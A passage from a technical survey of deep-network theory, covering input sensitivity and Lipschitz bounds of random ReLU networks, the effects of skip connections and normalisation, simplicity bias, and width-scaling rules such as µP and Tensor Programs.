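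This stability would disappear without trainable biases. Changing σ_w in a ReLU network with zero biases only rescales the output, so the weight part has the same relative variability in all three phases. The ordered phase also has a drawback, described in the last section: inputs merge. In the simulations, Θ(x, y) for two different inputs quickly approached Θ(x, x) as depth grew, so a training step on one input changes the outputs for all inputs by almost the same amount.

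Seleznova (2024), in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, concludes that the size of the initial weights and the ratio of depth to width, L/n, determine whether the infinite-width kernel theory describes a fully connected network. A width of 1,000 can therefore be enough for a network with ten layers but far too small for one with a thousand.

### The most sensitive input

All the results above concern an input chosen without looking at the weights. But the Lipschitz constant depends on the most sensitive input, which an adversary who knows the weights can search for.

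Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, bounded this constant for ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of width n. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, then narrowed the gap between the bounds. Both hold with high probability, and the table leaves out constant factors:

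| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, any biases | √d | √d | Geuchen and colleagues |
| L hidden layers, symmetric biases | √d | (3√2)^L √ln(en/(d+1)) √d | Geuchen and colleagues |
| L hidden layers, zero biases | √(d ln(eL)) | √(d ln(eL)) | Dirksen and colleagues |
| L hidden layers, Gaussian biases | √(d ln(eL)) | √d (√L + √ln n) | Dirksen and colleagues |

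The growth with √d comes from a convention. Both papers give the first layer's weights variance 2/n instead of the usual 2/d, and give the output weights variance 1. Using ordinary He initialisation divides every entry by √d, so the lower bounds no longer depend on the number of inputs.

Random networks can still be sensitive to small changes in their input. An image with d pixel values of order one has length about √d, but a change of length about 1 in the right direction can alter the output by as much as its typical size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so such a change is less than 2 per cent of the image's length.

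For networks with one hidden layer, the bounds match up to a constant, with almost no condition on width. For deeper networks, the first upper bound is very loose because the proof multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which greatly overstates the stretching. The bound's factor of (3√2)^L is about 1.9 million at ten layers.

Dirksen and colleagues removed the exponential factor. Their result requires the network to be wide enough but does not otherwise depend on width. At a fixed input, the gradient has length Θ(√d) at any depth. With zero biases, the gradient at the most sensitive input is longer only by a factor of order √ln(eL), which is 1 for one hidden layer and about 2.2 for 50.

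The extra factor arises because an adversary can choose among many different gradients in a deep network. At any one input, the derivative of the output in a fixed direction is like a single draw from a bell curve, with a typical size of about 1. Moving to another input switches some units on or off, which changes the derivative. These switches add up over the layers, so in a deep network even inputs about 1/L apart on the unit sphere have substantially different derivatives.

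In d dimensions, about e^(c d ln(eL)) inputs fit on the sphere at this spacing, for some constant c. The largest of M independent draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln M), which is of order √(d ln(eL)) when M is this number of inputs. A similar bound holds for the derivatives because they differ enough from one another, even though they are not independent.

The gap between typical and worst-case inputs is much larger if the adversary may change only one input value. At a typical input, the largest single derivative is of order √ln d, because it is the largest of d random values. At the worst input, it is of order √(d ln(eL)). For a CIFAR-10 image and a network with one hidden layer, these are about 3 and 55, ignoring constants. Typical sensitivity therefore predicts worst-case sensitivity fairly well when small changes can be spread over the whole image, but poorly when only one value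 can change.

These sharp bounds require very wide networks. The proof of the matching lower bound requires the width n to be at least a constant times d L⁶ ln(eL), which is over 10¹⁴ for 50 layers and CIFAR-10 images. L/n is practically zero in such a network, so the log-normal fluctuations are negligible. For 50 layers of width 100, no theorem here establishes how much more sensitive the network is at the worst input than at a typical one.

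When the width is much larger than dL², the Jacobian from the inputs to any hidden layer has a bounded spectral norm at a typical input, whatever the depth. This is consistent with the previous section, where input sensitivity at He initialisation grew like √L, because that calculation was for networks with as many inputs and outputs as hidden units, which have far more directions in which stretching can build up.

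With Gaussian biases, it is still unknown how fast the Lipschitz constant grows with depth. Biases cannot make it smaller than that of the same network without them, because far from the origin the biases are negligible relative to the signal and the two networks have nearly the same gradients. Biases could make it larger by increasing the gradients near the origin, and the known bounds allow any growth rate between √ln(eL) and √L.

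## How do skip connections, normalisation and activation functions affect sensitivity before training?

Unlike the plain networks considered so far, most networks in use have skip connections and rescale their features at regular points. Each of these changes how sensitivity builds up with depth, and some combinations behave very differently from either alone.

### Skip connections

The simplest residual block is a random linear layer whose output is added to its input:

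hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Whₗ₋₁.

If the weights have variance 1/n, Wh is about as long as h. In a wide layer it is also nearly at right angles to h, so the block's output, h + Wh, has roughly twice the squared norm of h. After 50 blocks the squared norm has grown by a factor of about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. Without skip connections, the same 50 layers would leave it roughly unchanged. Because the network is linear, the squared norm of a small change in the input grows by the same factor, and so does that of the gradient in the backward pass.

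Multiplying each block's output by 1/√L limits this growth. Each block then adds 1/L of the squared norm, so the squared norm grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)^L in total, which is 2.69 for 50 blocks and never exceeds e ≈ 2.718. A weaker multiplier of L^(−1/4) would allow growth by a factor of about 750 over 50 blocks. A multiplier of 1/L would limit growth to 2 per cent, so the blocks would contribute almost nothing at the start of training.

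Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, studied nonlinear blocks without a multiplier. In their main model, a block applies a weight matrix, an activation function and a second weight matrix. With weight variances σ_w²/n and σ_v²/n, each block multiplies the squared gradient by

1 + σ_v²σ_w² E[φ′(u)²]

on its way back. This is never less than 1, so on average gradients cannot vanish as they do in the ordered phase of a plain network. How fast they grow depends on the activation function:

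| Activation function | Squared size of features after l blocks | Growth of squared gradient over L blocks |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | Grows like l | e^(c√L) for a constant c |
| ReLU output raised to the power 0.8 | Grows like l⁵ | Grows like L^5.3 |
| ReLU | Exponential in l | Exponential in L |

With tanh, each block adds a bounded amount, so the squared features grow only linearly with depth. As they grow, more units end up on the flat parts of tanh, and the share on the steep part falls like 1/√l. Summing 1/√l over L blocks gives an exponent proportional to √L. In a simpler version of the model with one weight matrix per block and σ_w = 1, the leading term is about 1,800 for 50 blocks and 3.4 million for 200. Quadrupling the depth squares this term, whereas exponential growth would raise it to the fourth power.

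A ReLU block's output grows in proportion to its input, as in the linear example. At σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, each block multiplies the squared features by about 2.27, and values in the researchers' networks exceeded the largest number the computer could store after about 100 layers. The weight gradients are still the same size in every block, because backward signals shrink towards the output at the same rate as the features grow.

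Yang and Schoenholz then trained grids of these networks on handwritten digits. For tanh networks, the best initial weights were those that limited gradient growth. In the main model, the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy was σ_w² ≈ 145/L. This resembles the 1/√L multiplier, because a variance proportional to 1/L means weights proportional to 1/√L.

For ReLU the result was the opposite, and the most accurate networks were those just short of numerical overflow. Yang and Schoenholz attribute this to the growing distance between the features of different inputs. The ReLU experiment alone cannot establish that, because distances, features and gradients all grow at the same rate. They grow at different rates when the activation function is a power of ReLU, and in those networks accuracy followed distance and had no visible relation to gradient growth. The networks had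 no normalisation, and the only task was easy. But both results imply that the best initial weights depend on a residual network's depth, so He initialisation cannot suit every depth.

### Batch normalisation

Normalisation seems a natural way to stop features from growing. Batch normalisation, long a standard part of image networks, takes a unit's values over all the inputs in a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The paper that introduced the method conjectured that it would also bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1, which would stabilise gradients.

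Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in a plain network at initialisation. With ReLU and large batches, the squared gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467 per layer, or about 200 million over 50 layers. Smaller batches make it grow faster, and their formula gives a factor of 1.79 per layer for batches of eight.

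The rate comes from how batch normalisation rescales ReLU outputs. ReLU halves the squares of both signals and small changes, and He initialisation doubles them to compensate. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the features of different inputs overlap, and about 1/π (32 per cent) of the squared signal in the next layer is common to the whole batch. Batch normalisation removes this part by subtracting the batch mean, then has to multiply squares by 2/(1 − 1/π) ≈ 2.93 instead of 2 to bring the remaining 68 per cent back to variance 1. A small change to one input loses almost nothing when the mean is subtracted but is magnified just as much, so its square grows by a factor of 2.93/2 ≈ 1.467 per layer.

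Changing the size of the initial weights does not help, because doubling the weights also doubles the standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by. The activation function matters more, but Yang and colleagues proved that the growth factor is above 1 for every choice. The factor is smallest for a linear network, where it is (B − 2)/(B − 3) for batches of size B and so approaches 1 as batches grow. The proof assumes that all pairs of inputs in a batch become equally correlated in deep layers. Simulations support this assumption for the usual activation functions, and Yang and colleagues proved it for linear networks.

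The output also becomes very sensitive to the input. In one demonstration, two batches of 64 points differed in only one point. A linear network with batch normalisation made the batches increasingly different with depth, because changing one point changes the mean and standard deviation used to normalise all the others.

ReLU networks with batch normalisation could not learn handwritten digits at any batch size when they were deeper than about 50 layers, and the limit was nearly the same with CIFAR-10 and with another training algorithm. Networks of 10 to 50 layers did train, even though their gradients exploded at the start. The first training step made the weights of the early layers enormous. Because batch normalisation makes a layer's gradient inversely proportional to the size of its weights, this evened out the gradients across layers. In deeper networks, the early layers' weights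 grew so large that their gradients became too small, and those layers then hardly changed. Making the network closer to linear raised the depth limit, as did increasing the small constant that prevents division by zero to about 1, far above its usual value.

### Why the combination works

Sensitivity grows exponentially with depth in ReLU networks that have skip connections but no normalisation, and in networks that have batch normalisation but no skip connections. Image networks routinely use both and train at great depth. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, explains why the combination works.

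Labatie adds a little random noise to the input and measures, at each layer, the variance of the noise and the variance of the features across inputs. The normalised sensitivity is the square root of the ratio of noise variance to feature variance, divided by the same quantity at the input. Multiplying all the features by a constant changes the Jacobian but not the normalised sensitivity.

Batch normalisation inside each block keeps the block's output at roughly the same variance whatever the size of the running sum. After l blocks, the sum therefore contains about l + 1 contributions of similar size, and a new block makes up only a small part of it. If the block alone would multiply the squared sensitivity by 1 + η, adding its output to the sum multiplies it by only about

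1 + η/(l + 1).

The product of these factors grows like l^η, a power of depth instead of an exponential. If each block has one layer and η = 0.467, as calculated above, the squared sensitivity rises about fivefold over 50 blocks, compared with a factor of 200 million in the plain network.

In Labatie's simulations with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 500 residual blocks of two layers each changed the signal about as much as the first 15 layers of a plain batch-normalised network. The argument requires only that the blocks' outputs have bounded variance, so normalisation isn't essential. Blocks with tanh activations meet that condition without it, but ReLU blocks need something to control their input.

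### Layer normalisation in transformers

Transformers use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation over a layer's units for each input separately. It does this without using other inputs in the batch, so the mechanism behind batch normalisation's factor of 1.467 is absent. In a wide plain ReLU network without biases, layer normalisation keeps the average size of small input changes constant from layer to layer, as He initialisation does, but for any weight variance.

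Most current language models are pre-norm: they normalise the input to each block and leave the running sum alone. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes this as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + F(Norm(hₗ₋₁)),

where F is the block's computation. The block responds to the direction of h and hardly at all to its length. The running sum meanwhile keeps growing, like √L when the blocks' contributions are independent. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that the next block would need an output of about the same length to overwrite it. A block that adds a vector of length 1 to a sum of length 1 turns it by about 45 degrees. After 100 blocks, the same addition turns it by less than 6 degrees.

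This dilution also limits sensitivity. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how gradients grow across the layers of a random transformer and checked the results against deep vision transformers. With pre-norm, gradients grow like a power of depth. In some recent designs that replace layer normalisation with a function like tanh applied to each entry, they grow as a stretched exponential, like the e^(c√L) growth in tanh residual networks. Alekseev argues that this faster growth is why such designs need more careful tuning.

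The older post-norm design normalises the sum of each block's input and output. According to *Peri-LN* (2025), this keeps the variance of the features nearly constant at initialisation, while under pre-norm it grows linearly with depth. However, repeated normalisation can weaken gradients. If a block's output is as large as its input, normalising their sum halves the earlier signal's share of the squared magnitude. After 50 such blocks, the network input's direct share is 2⁻⁵⁰.

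Training makes the growth under pre-norm much steeper. *Peri-LN* describes it as exponential once weight updates start to amplify the blocks' outputs. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) finds running sums up to 120 times larger than in a design built to prevent such growth, and argues that later layers therefore contribute less relative to the computation they use, a problem known as the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the outputs of individual blocks grow only moderately during training, so much of the growth may come from accumulation along the skip path.

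A popular remedy, which *IMU-1* (2026) credits to Sun and colleagues, divides the normalised input of block l by √l. At initialisation this should give later blocks less influence, although it is intended to give them more. If a block's output is proportional to its input, the squared contributions become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum over L blocks grows only like ln L, but in a network of 100 blocks the last block's share falls from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Any gain for later blocks therefore has to come from restraining growth during training. The evidence for such a gain is mixed. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models trained with this scaling settled on their predictions at earlier layers than ordinary models did, which suggests that they relied less on their later layers.

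*LayerRoPE* (2026) disputes that the growth of the running sum is a fault. Across 16 trained language models, the learned scale factors of the normalisation layers grew and changed direction steadily with depth, which the paper interprets as a signal of each block's position in the network. A design that lets the sum grow but regulates each block according to its depth matched the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model with 3.4 times less compute, and it kept improving up to 512 layers. These results are good evidence that deep networks can learn despite a large running sum, but weaker evidence for the paper's interpretation, since the design could work for other reasons.

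### Activation functions and simple functions

Jacobians describe how a network's output responds to tiny changes in its input. Inputs made of d bits, each −1 or 1, help show what kind of function a random network computes. The smallest possible change to such an input is flipping one bit. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) analysed wide networks on these inputs.

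Every function of d bits is a unique weighted sum of products of the bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

This is the function's Fourier expansion, and the degree of a term is the number of bits it multiplies together. Flipping a bit reverses the sign of every term that contains it and leaves the others alone, so high-degree terms are affected by more of the possible flips. Averaged over all inputs and bits,

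mean squared change = (4/d) × (average degree) × (mean square of the function),

where each term counts towards the average in proportion to its squared coefficient. If the output is always −1 or 1, the chance that a random flip changes it is the average degree divided by d. The majority vote has an average degree of 1.5, so a flip changes the result half the time.

In an infinitely wide random network, the coefficients are independent and normally distributed, with a variance that depends only on the degree. When d is large, the average degree is the slope at c = 1 of the function that maps the correlation c between two inputs to the correlation between their outputs. For ReLU without biases, this slope is 1 at any depth and any weight size, so with 128 bits, flipping one causes a mean squared change of only about 3 per cent of the output's mean square. For S-shaped functions in the chaotic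 phase, the slope is about χ^L, and sensitivity grows exponentially with depth until the average degree levels off near d/2, where flipping one bit changes the output as much as choosing a new input.

Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random networks with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units, and rounded each output to one of two values. With ReLU, one function came up in more than 10 per cent of the draws. With erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh, and σ_w² = 4, no function came up twice. Their theory explains the difference. At the ReLU setting σ_w² = σ_b² = 2, the constant term accounts for more than 80 per cent of the variance. In an erf network with 32 layers, σ_w² = 4 and no biases, all the terms of odd degree have equal variance and the even ones vanish. The function such a network computes is white noise, except that flipping every input bit flips the sign of the output.

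This result refutes earlier researchers' proposal that neural networks in general are biased towards simple functions. Yang and Salman did prove a weaker claim, that among terms of even degree, or among terms of odd degree, a higher-degree term never has a larger variance than a lower-degree one. But there can be many more terms of the higher degree (with seven bits, there are 35 of degree three and 7 of degree one), so their total variance can still be larger.

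### The best depth for a given function

Insensitivity to small changes does not mean that depth has no effect on ReLU networks. Expanding the correlation map given earlier in powers of c shows how the variance of a wide ReLU network without biases divides between degrees when d is large:

| Hidden layers | Constant | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
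| 1 | 32% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 49% | 30% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 11% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 4 | 68% | 14% | 8% | 3.4% | 6% |
| 10 | 87% | 3% | 3% | 1.5% | 5% |

Greater depth here moves the non-constant part of the function towards higher degrees. It also makes the constant part larger, which is the merging of inputs seen in plain ReLU networks. The share of any one nonzero degree therefore rises at first (unless it starts at its peak) and later falls. The share of degree three peaks at three hidden layers.

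Yang and Salman call the depth at the peak the optimal depth. They computed these shares for 128-bit inputs and up to 128 hidden layers, for both random networks and the neural tangent kernel, and found that the optimal depth rises with degree. They then trained ReLU networks of different depths to reproduce polynomials of known degree. The depth with the lowest error also rose with degree, and adding layers beyond that depth increased the error. They also found an optimal depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the share of variance only roughly predicts error, but it shows that extra depth can hurt for reasons other than unstable gradients.

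### Comparing the parts

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the components separately. They gave small networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of two-dimensional inputs, and measured the average frequency of the output, which is high if the output fluctuates rapidly across the grid. Two other measures of complexity gave similar results.

ReLU networks produced simple patterns at every depth from one to six layers and with weights up to ten times the usual size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Gating, in which a layer multiplies two signals together, raised complexity even with ReLU. Width had no effect on complexity, which fits the earlier finding that width does not change average sensitivity.

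Skip connections lowered complexity to almost the minimum for every activation function. Average frequency ignores the overall scale of the output, so it can be low even when gradients grow exponentially, as they do in residual networks. The linear residual network at the start of this section multiplies squared changes by 10¹⁵. Its Jacobian is huge because its output is huge, but it still computes a linear function, which is about as simple as a function can be.

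Teney and colleagues also generated text from GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Switching the activation function to ReLU made them even simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. The pattern in small networks therefore seems to hold in transformers too.

### Ordered and chaotic starting points

If simple starting functions help a network to generalise, making them less simple should make it generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They weakened the bias of tanh networks towards simple functions by raising σ_w from 1 to 8, deep into the chaotic phase. They trained networks with ten layers of 40 units to learn functions of seven bits, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested the networks on the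 other 64.

On simple target functions, the networks that started at σ_w = 8 made far more test errors than those that started at σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. The number of functions doubles with each additional bit needed to describe them. At σ_w = 1, the probability of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions rises, so all levels of complexity are roughly equally likely. At σ_w = 8, in the chaotic networks, it falls more slowly, so complex functions are more likely overall, even though the researchers estimate that each of the simplest functions is still about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average function.

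Larger initial weights also change how a network trains, so worse test results alone would not prove that the starting functions caused them. Mingard and colleagues therefore estimated how complex the learned functions would be if training picked a random network from those that fit the data. The estimate closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, at both values of σ_w. This makes the starting bias the more likely explanation, at least for small networks on this task.

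The evidence for images is less direct because those problems were too large for the same estimate. Tanh networks trained to perfect accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images generalised worse when they started with larger weights or had more layers. When the researchers made the digit task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels, the advantage of the simpler starting point shrank.

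## Why do wide networks blow up or stop learning features during training?

A network of width n can start with features and outputs of order one and still blow up or fail to learn features from the first training step, because the random sums from its initial weights grow like √n while the aligned sums from its updates grow like n. At fixed depth, this difference determines which learning rates a wide network can use and whether its features change at all.

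### One step through a hidden layer

Yang and Hu work through the smallest network that has a full n × n matrix in the middle. It has two hidden layers and no activation function:

h₁ = Ux, h₂ = Wh₁, f = Vh₂.

Let the input x be a single number of order one. Under SP the entries of U have variance 1, and those of W and V have variance 1/n, so every feature and the output start with a typical size of 1. To isolate the hidden layer, train only W, for one step, on one example. Let κ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is also of order one. The gradient with respect to W is κVᵀh₁ᵀ, so after a step with learning rate η

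new h₂ = h₂ − ηκ |h₁|² Vᵀ,
new f = f − ηκ |h₁|² |V|².

The squared length |h₁|² adds up n squares of order one, so it is about n. The entries of V have a typical size of 1/√n, so |V|² is about 1. The step therefore changes each feature by about ηκ√n and the output by about ηκn. With κ = 1 and a width of 10,000, this gives:

| Learning rate | Change in each feature of h₂ | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
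| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

With a fixed learning rate, the network's output changes by an amount proportional to its width n. Dividing the rate by n prevents this, but each feature then moves by only 1/√n. The network still learns despite these small feature changes, which is called lazy training.

Training all the layers leads to the same conclusion. Yang and Hu proved that under SP, a network of any fixed depth needs a learning rate of order 1/n or less to keep its outputs finite as the width n grows, and that at such learning rates its features do not change during training in the infinite-width limit. When they trained ReLU networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/n, as predicted.

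### Smaller output weights

In every row of the table, the output changes √n times as much as a feature does. The step moves h₂ along V, and V then multiplies that movement, so all n terms of the product have the same sign. Each term is 1/√n times the feature change, so their sum is √n times that change.

The remedy is to shrink the entries of V from 1/√n to 1/n. If each feature then changes by 1, the output changes by n × 1/n = 1. Before training, however, the terms of Vh₂ have random signs, so the output is about √n × 1/n = 1/√n, or 0.01 at width 10,000. It grows to order one through training.

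Each layer also needs its own learning rate, and under stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the plain gradient steps used so far) one can read the rates off the same network:

- **Hidden weights.** A step changes each feature of h₂ by ηκ|h₁|² times an entry of V. This is now ηκ × n × 1/n, so a constant rate works.
- **Output weights.** A step changes V by −ηκh₂, which changes the output by ηκ|h₂|², or about ηκn. The rate must be of order 1/n.
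- **Input weights.** The gradient that reaches U has entries of order 1/n, and there is no long sum to amplify it, because the number of inputs does not grow. The rate must be of order n.

Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, however small its gradient is. How η must scale with width then depends only on the number of terms in the aligned sum. Hidden and output weights feed sums of n terms and need a rate of order 1/n, while input weights can keep a constant rate.

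Together these choices make up µP. *Tensor Programs V* extended the rule from SGD to Adam. For a network with d inputs and hidden layers of width n it reads as follows, with SP in brackets where it differs:

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1/d | 1/n | 1/n² (SP: 1/n) |
| Learning rate, SGD | n (SP: 1) | 1 | 1/n (SP: 1) |
| Learning rate, Adam | 1 | 1/n (SP: 1) | 1/n (SP: 1) |

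Biases take the same learning rates as input weights. Each entry can be multiplied by a constant. A common choice is to pick a base width, such as 128, and replace n with n/128 wherever µP differs from SP. µP and SP are then identical at width 128 and differ more as the network widens.

Transformers also need a change to how attention is scaled. An attention layer computes how much one position in a text draws on another from the dot product of a query and a key, two vectors with d entries each. Standard practice divides this product, the attention logit, by √d, which suits unrelated vectors. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so their product grows like d, and µP divides by d instead.

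Yang, Simon and Bernstein later derived the same table from conditions on spectral norms.

### Every rule of this kind

Could a different rule do as well? Yang and Hu answered this for a whole family of rules, which they call abc-parametrisations. Each rule sets three kinds of exponent:

- a multiplier, Wₗ = n^(−aₗ) wₗ, where training adjusts wₗ;
- an initial variance of n^(−2bₗ) for the entries of wₗ;
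- a learning rate of η n^(−c), shared by all layers.

The multiplier gives each layer its own effective learning rate. The gradient with respect to w is n^(−a) times the gradient with respect to W, and the multiplier scales the resulting change in w by n^(−a) again. W therefore moves as if its learning rate were η n^(−c−2a). In this notation, µP has c = 0, b = 1/2 everywhere, and a equal to −1/2 for the input layer, 0 for hidden layers and 1/2 for the output layer. These exponents reproduce the SGD rates n, 1 and 1/n.

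Write a_out and b_out for the output layer's exponents. Training changes each feature in the last hidden layer by an amount of order n^(−r), where

r = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + min over l of (2aₗ, plus 1 if l is the input layer),

and l runs over all layers except the output layer. Each part has a simple origin. The first minimum gives the size of the output weights, either as they started or as training has changed them, because the gradients that reach the earlier layers are proportional to these weights. The terms c and 2aₗ come from the learning rate. The −1 comes from the aligned sum over n units, and the input layer gets it back because its sum does not grow.

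Yang and Hu call a rule stable if features start at order one and neither features nor outputs grow without limit as the width does. This amounts to three sets of conditions:

- At the start, a + b = 0 for the input layer, a + b = 1/2 for hidden layers, and a_out + b_out ≥ 1/2.
- Features do not blow up: r ≥ 0.
- Outputs do not blow up: 2a_out + c ≥ 1, which limits the effect of changes in the output weights, and a_out + b_out + r ≥ 1, which limits the effect of changed features on the original output weights.

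If both inequalities for the outputs are strict, the output never moves in the limit, and the rule is trivial. Applying the formulas to the rules met so far gives:

| Rule | r | 2a_out + c | a_out + b_out + r | Wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP, constant learning rate | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | Features and outputs blow up |
| SP, rate of order 1/√n | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Features change by Θ(1), outputs blow up |
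| SP, rate of order 1/n | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Stable, features barely move |
| NTP | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Stable, features barely move |
| µP | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stable, features change by Θ(1) |

The central theorem, the Dynamical Dichotomy, covers all stable, nontrivial rules. If r = 0, the network learns features in the limit. If r > 0, its output follows kernel gradient descent, so every step changes the outputs exactly as in the first-order formula for the neural tangent kernel, with a kernel K(x, x′) that stays the same throughout training. No choice of exponents produces an intermediate case, such as a wide network that learns features a little or follows a slightly improved version of the kernel equation.

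Under every stable rule that learns features, not just µP, the network's initial output also goes to zero as the width n grows. With r = 0, the last stability condition requires a_out + b_out ≥ 1, so the initial output weights have entries of order 1/n or smaller, and a random sum of n such terms vanishes in the limit.

In the kernel regime, pretraining does not help a network learn a later task. Engineers often train a network on a large task, then replace its output layer and train the new layer on a different task. If the features did not change during pretraining, this works no better than starting from a random network. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining gives no advantage even when all the weights are retrained on the new task.

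µP isn't the only rule with r = 0. Taking SP, dividing the output by √n and keeping a constant learning rate is enough for the later hidden layers to learn. But a step then changes the first layer's features by only 1/n, so the first layer is effectively frozen. µP is the only stable rule in the family under which the update of every layer has an effect of order one and the initial output weights matter too. This is the sense in which its updates are maximal.

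The theorem covers only SGD on plain networks with tanh or a smoothed version of ReLU, with the number of training steps fixed as the width goes to infinity. It fails for some linear networks. Training only W in the three-matrix example under µP changes the features of h₂ by order one, yet the output follows kernel gradient descent exactly.

### Following the limit through training

These arguments cover only one training step, but a proof has to cover all of them. In a very wide network, the entries of any feature vector behave like independent draws from one distribution throughout training. Yang's method, Tensor Programs, uses this to follow a single random variable instead of the vector's n entries.

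The method first writes out the whole of training, forward and backward passes included, as a long list of just three operations:

- **Apply a function to each entry of a vector.** The same function applies to the random variable.
- **Average over the entries.** The average becomes an expected value, which is an ordinary number with no randomness left.
- **Multiply by an initial random matrix W.** The result is a bell curve whose variance is the mean square of the entries that went in, plus a correction.

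The listed operations are enough to express updates. Applying a past update to the current features gives an old gradient vector multiplied by an average over the units, and the list already includes both.

The correction arises because the forward pass uses W and the backward pass uses Wᵀ. After one step, the features entering W contain a piece of the form Wᵀz, so the next forward pass computes WWᵀz. Its i-th entry is

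zᵢ × (Wᵢ₁² + Wᵢ₂² + … + Wᵢₙ²) + terms with random signs.

The squares add up to about 1, so the result contains a full copy of z in addition to the bell-curve term. Schoenholz and colleagues treated the backward weights as independent of the forward ones, which gives the correct limit for the first backward pass but the wrong one from the second forward pass on.

Yang's Master Theorem guarantees that averages over the entries of the real network's vectors converge to the values this bookkeeping predicts. The theorem covers almost any architecture and requires only mild smoothness conditions.

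An infinitely wide linear µP network with one input, one hidden layer and one output behaves exactly like a network with two hidden units, whose input weights start at (0, 1) and whose output weights start at (1, 0), so the output starts at zero. If x = 1, the target is y and the loss is half the squared error, one step moves the input weights to (ηy, 1) and the output weights to (1, ηy), and the output becomes 2ηy. The kernel K(1, 1), which is the sum of the four squared weights, rises from 2 to 2 + 2η²y². Under NTP, it would stay fixed in the infinite-width limit.

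With nonlinear activation functions, the computation needed to find the limit exactly can grow exponentially with the number of training steps. Yang and Hu therefore compared the nonlinear limit with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 for only a few steps, and used linear networks for their tests on real data. *Tensor Programs V* does not compute limits. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* avoids the exponential growth by changing the training algorithm to a form of projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 and a few-shot task, the limit of the altered algorithm performed better than ordinary finite networks.

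### Does feature learning help?

Yang and Hu chose two tasks that depend on good features. The first is Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as vectors. A linear network with one hidden layer learns to predict a word from its neighbours, and its hidden features become the word's vector. The test asks for analogies, such as which word is to "man" as "queen" is to "woman". They trained on two extracts from Wikipedia and measured the percentage of correct answers:

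| Training text | µP, width 256 | µP, width 1,024 | µP, infinite width | Kernel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 (71,291 distinct words) | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0 |
| fil9 (142,276 distinct words) | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0 |

The zeros could be predicted without an experiment, because in the kernel limit the word vectors stay random and the network picks its answer at random from the whole vocabulary. The steady rise towards the µP limit is more informative, because it suggests that networks people can build behave like the limit that learns features.

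The other test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After pretraining, the network is given one example of each of five new characters and has to recognise further examples. Guessing would score 20 per cent. The kernel limit of a linear network scored 41.7 per cent, while a finite linear network with only eight hidden units scored 64.5 per cent. The infinite-width µP network also clearly beat the kernel limit of a ReLU network, so on this task learning features mattered more than having a nonlinear activation function.

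Both tests used shallow linear networks. *Tensor Programs V* ran a more practical test, training transformers of various widths with Adam for four steps and recording how far three quantities moved from their starting values. Under SP, the changes in the logits (the final outputs, before conversion to probabilities) and in the attention logits grew with width, but the changes in the word embeddings (the first layer's features) did not. Under µP, none of the three changes grew with width.

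So lowering a single learning rate cannot repair SP, because a rate low enough to control the logits of a very wide transformer leaves its word embeddings almost untrained. Consistent with this, a transformer of width 8,192 reached a lower training loss under µP than under SP, even after the SP learning rate was tuned separately.

### Copying settings from a small network

If every layer's updates have the same effect at every width, the best learning rate should stay about the same as width changes. One could then tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one, a method *Tensor Programs V* calls µTransfer.

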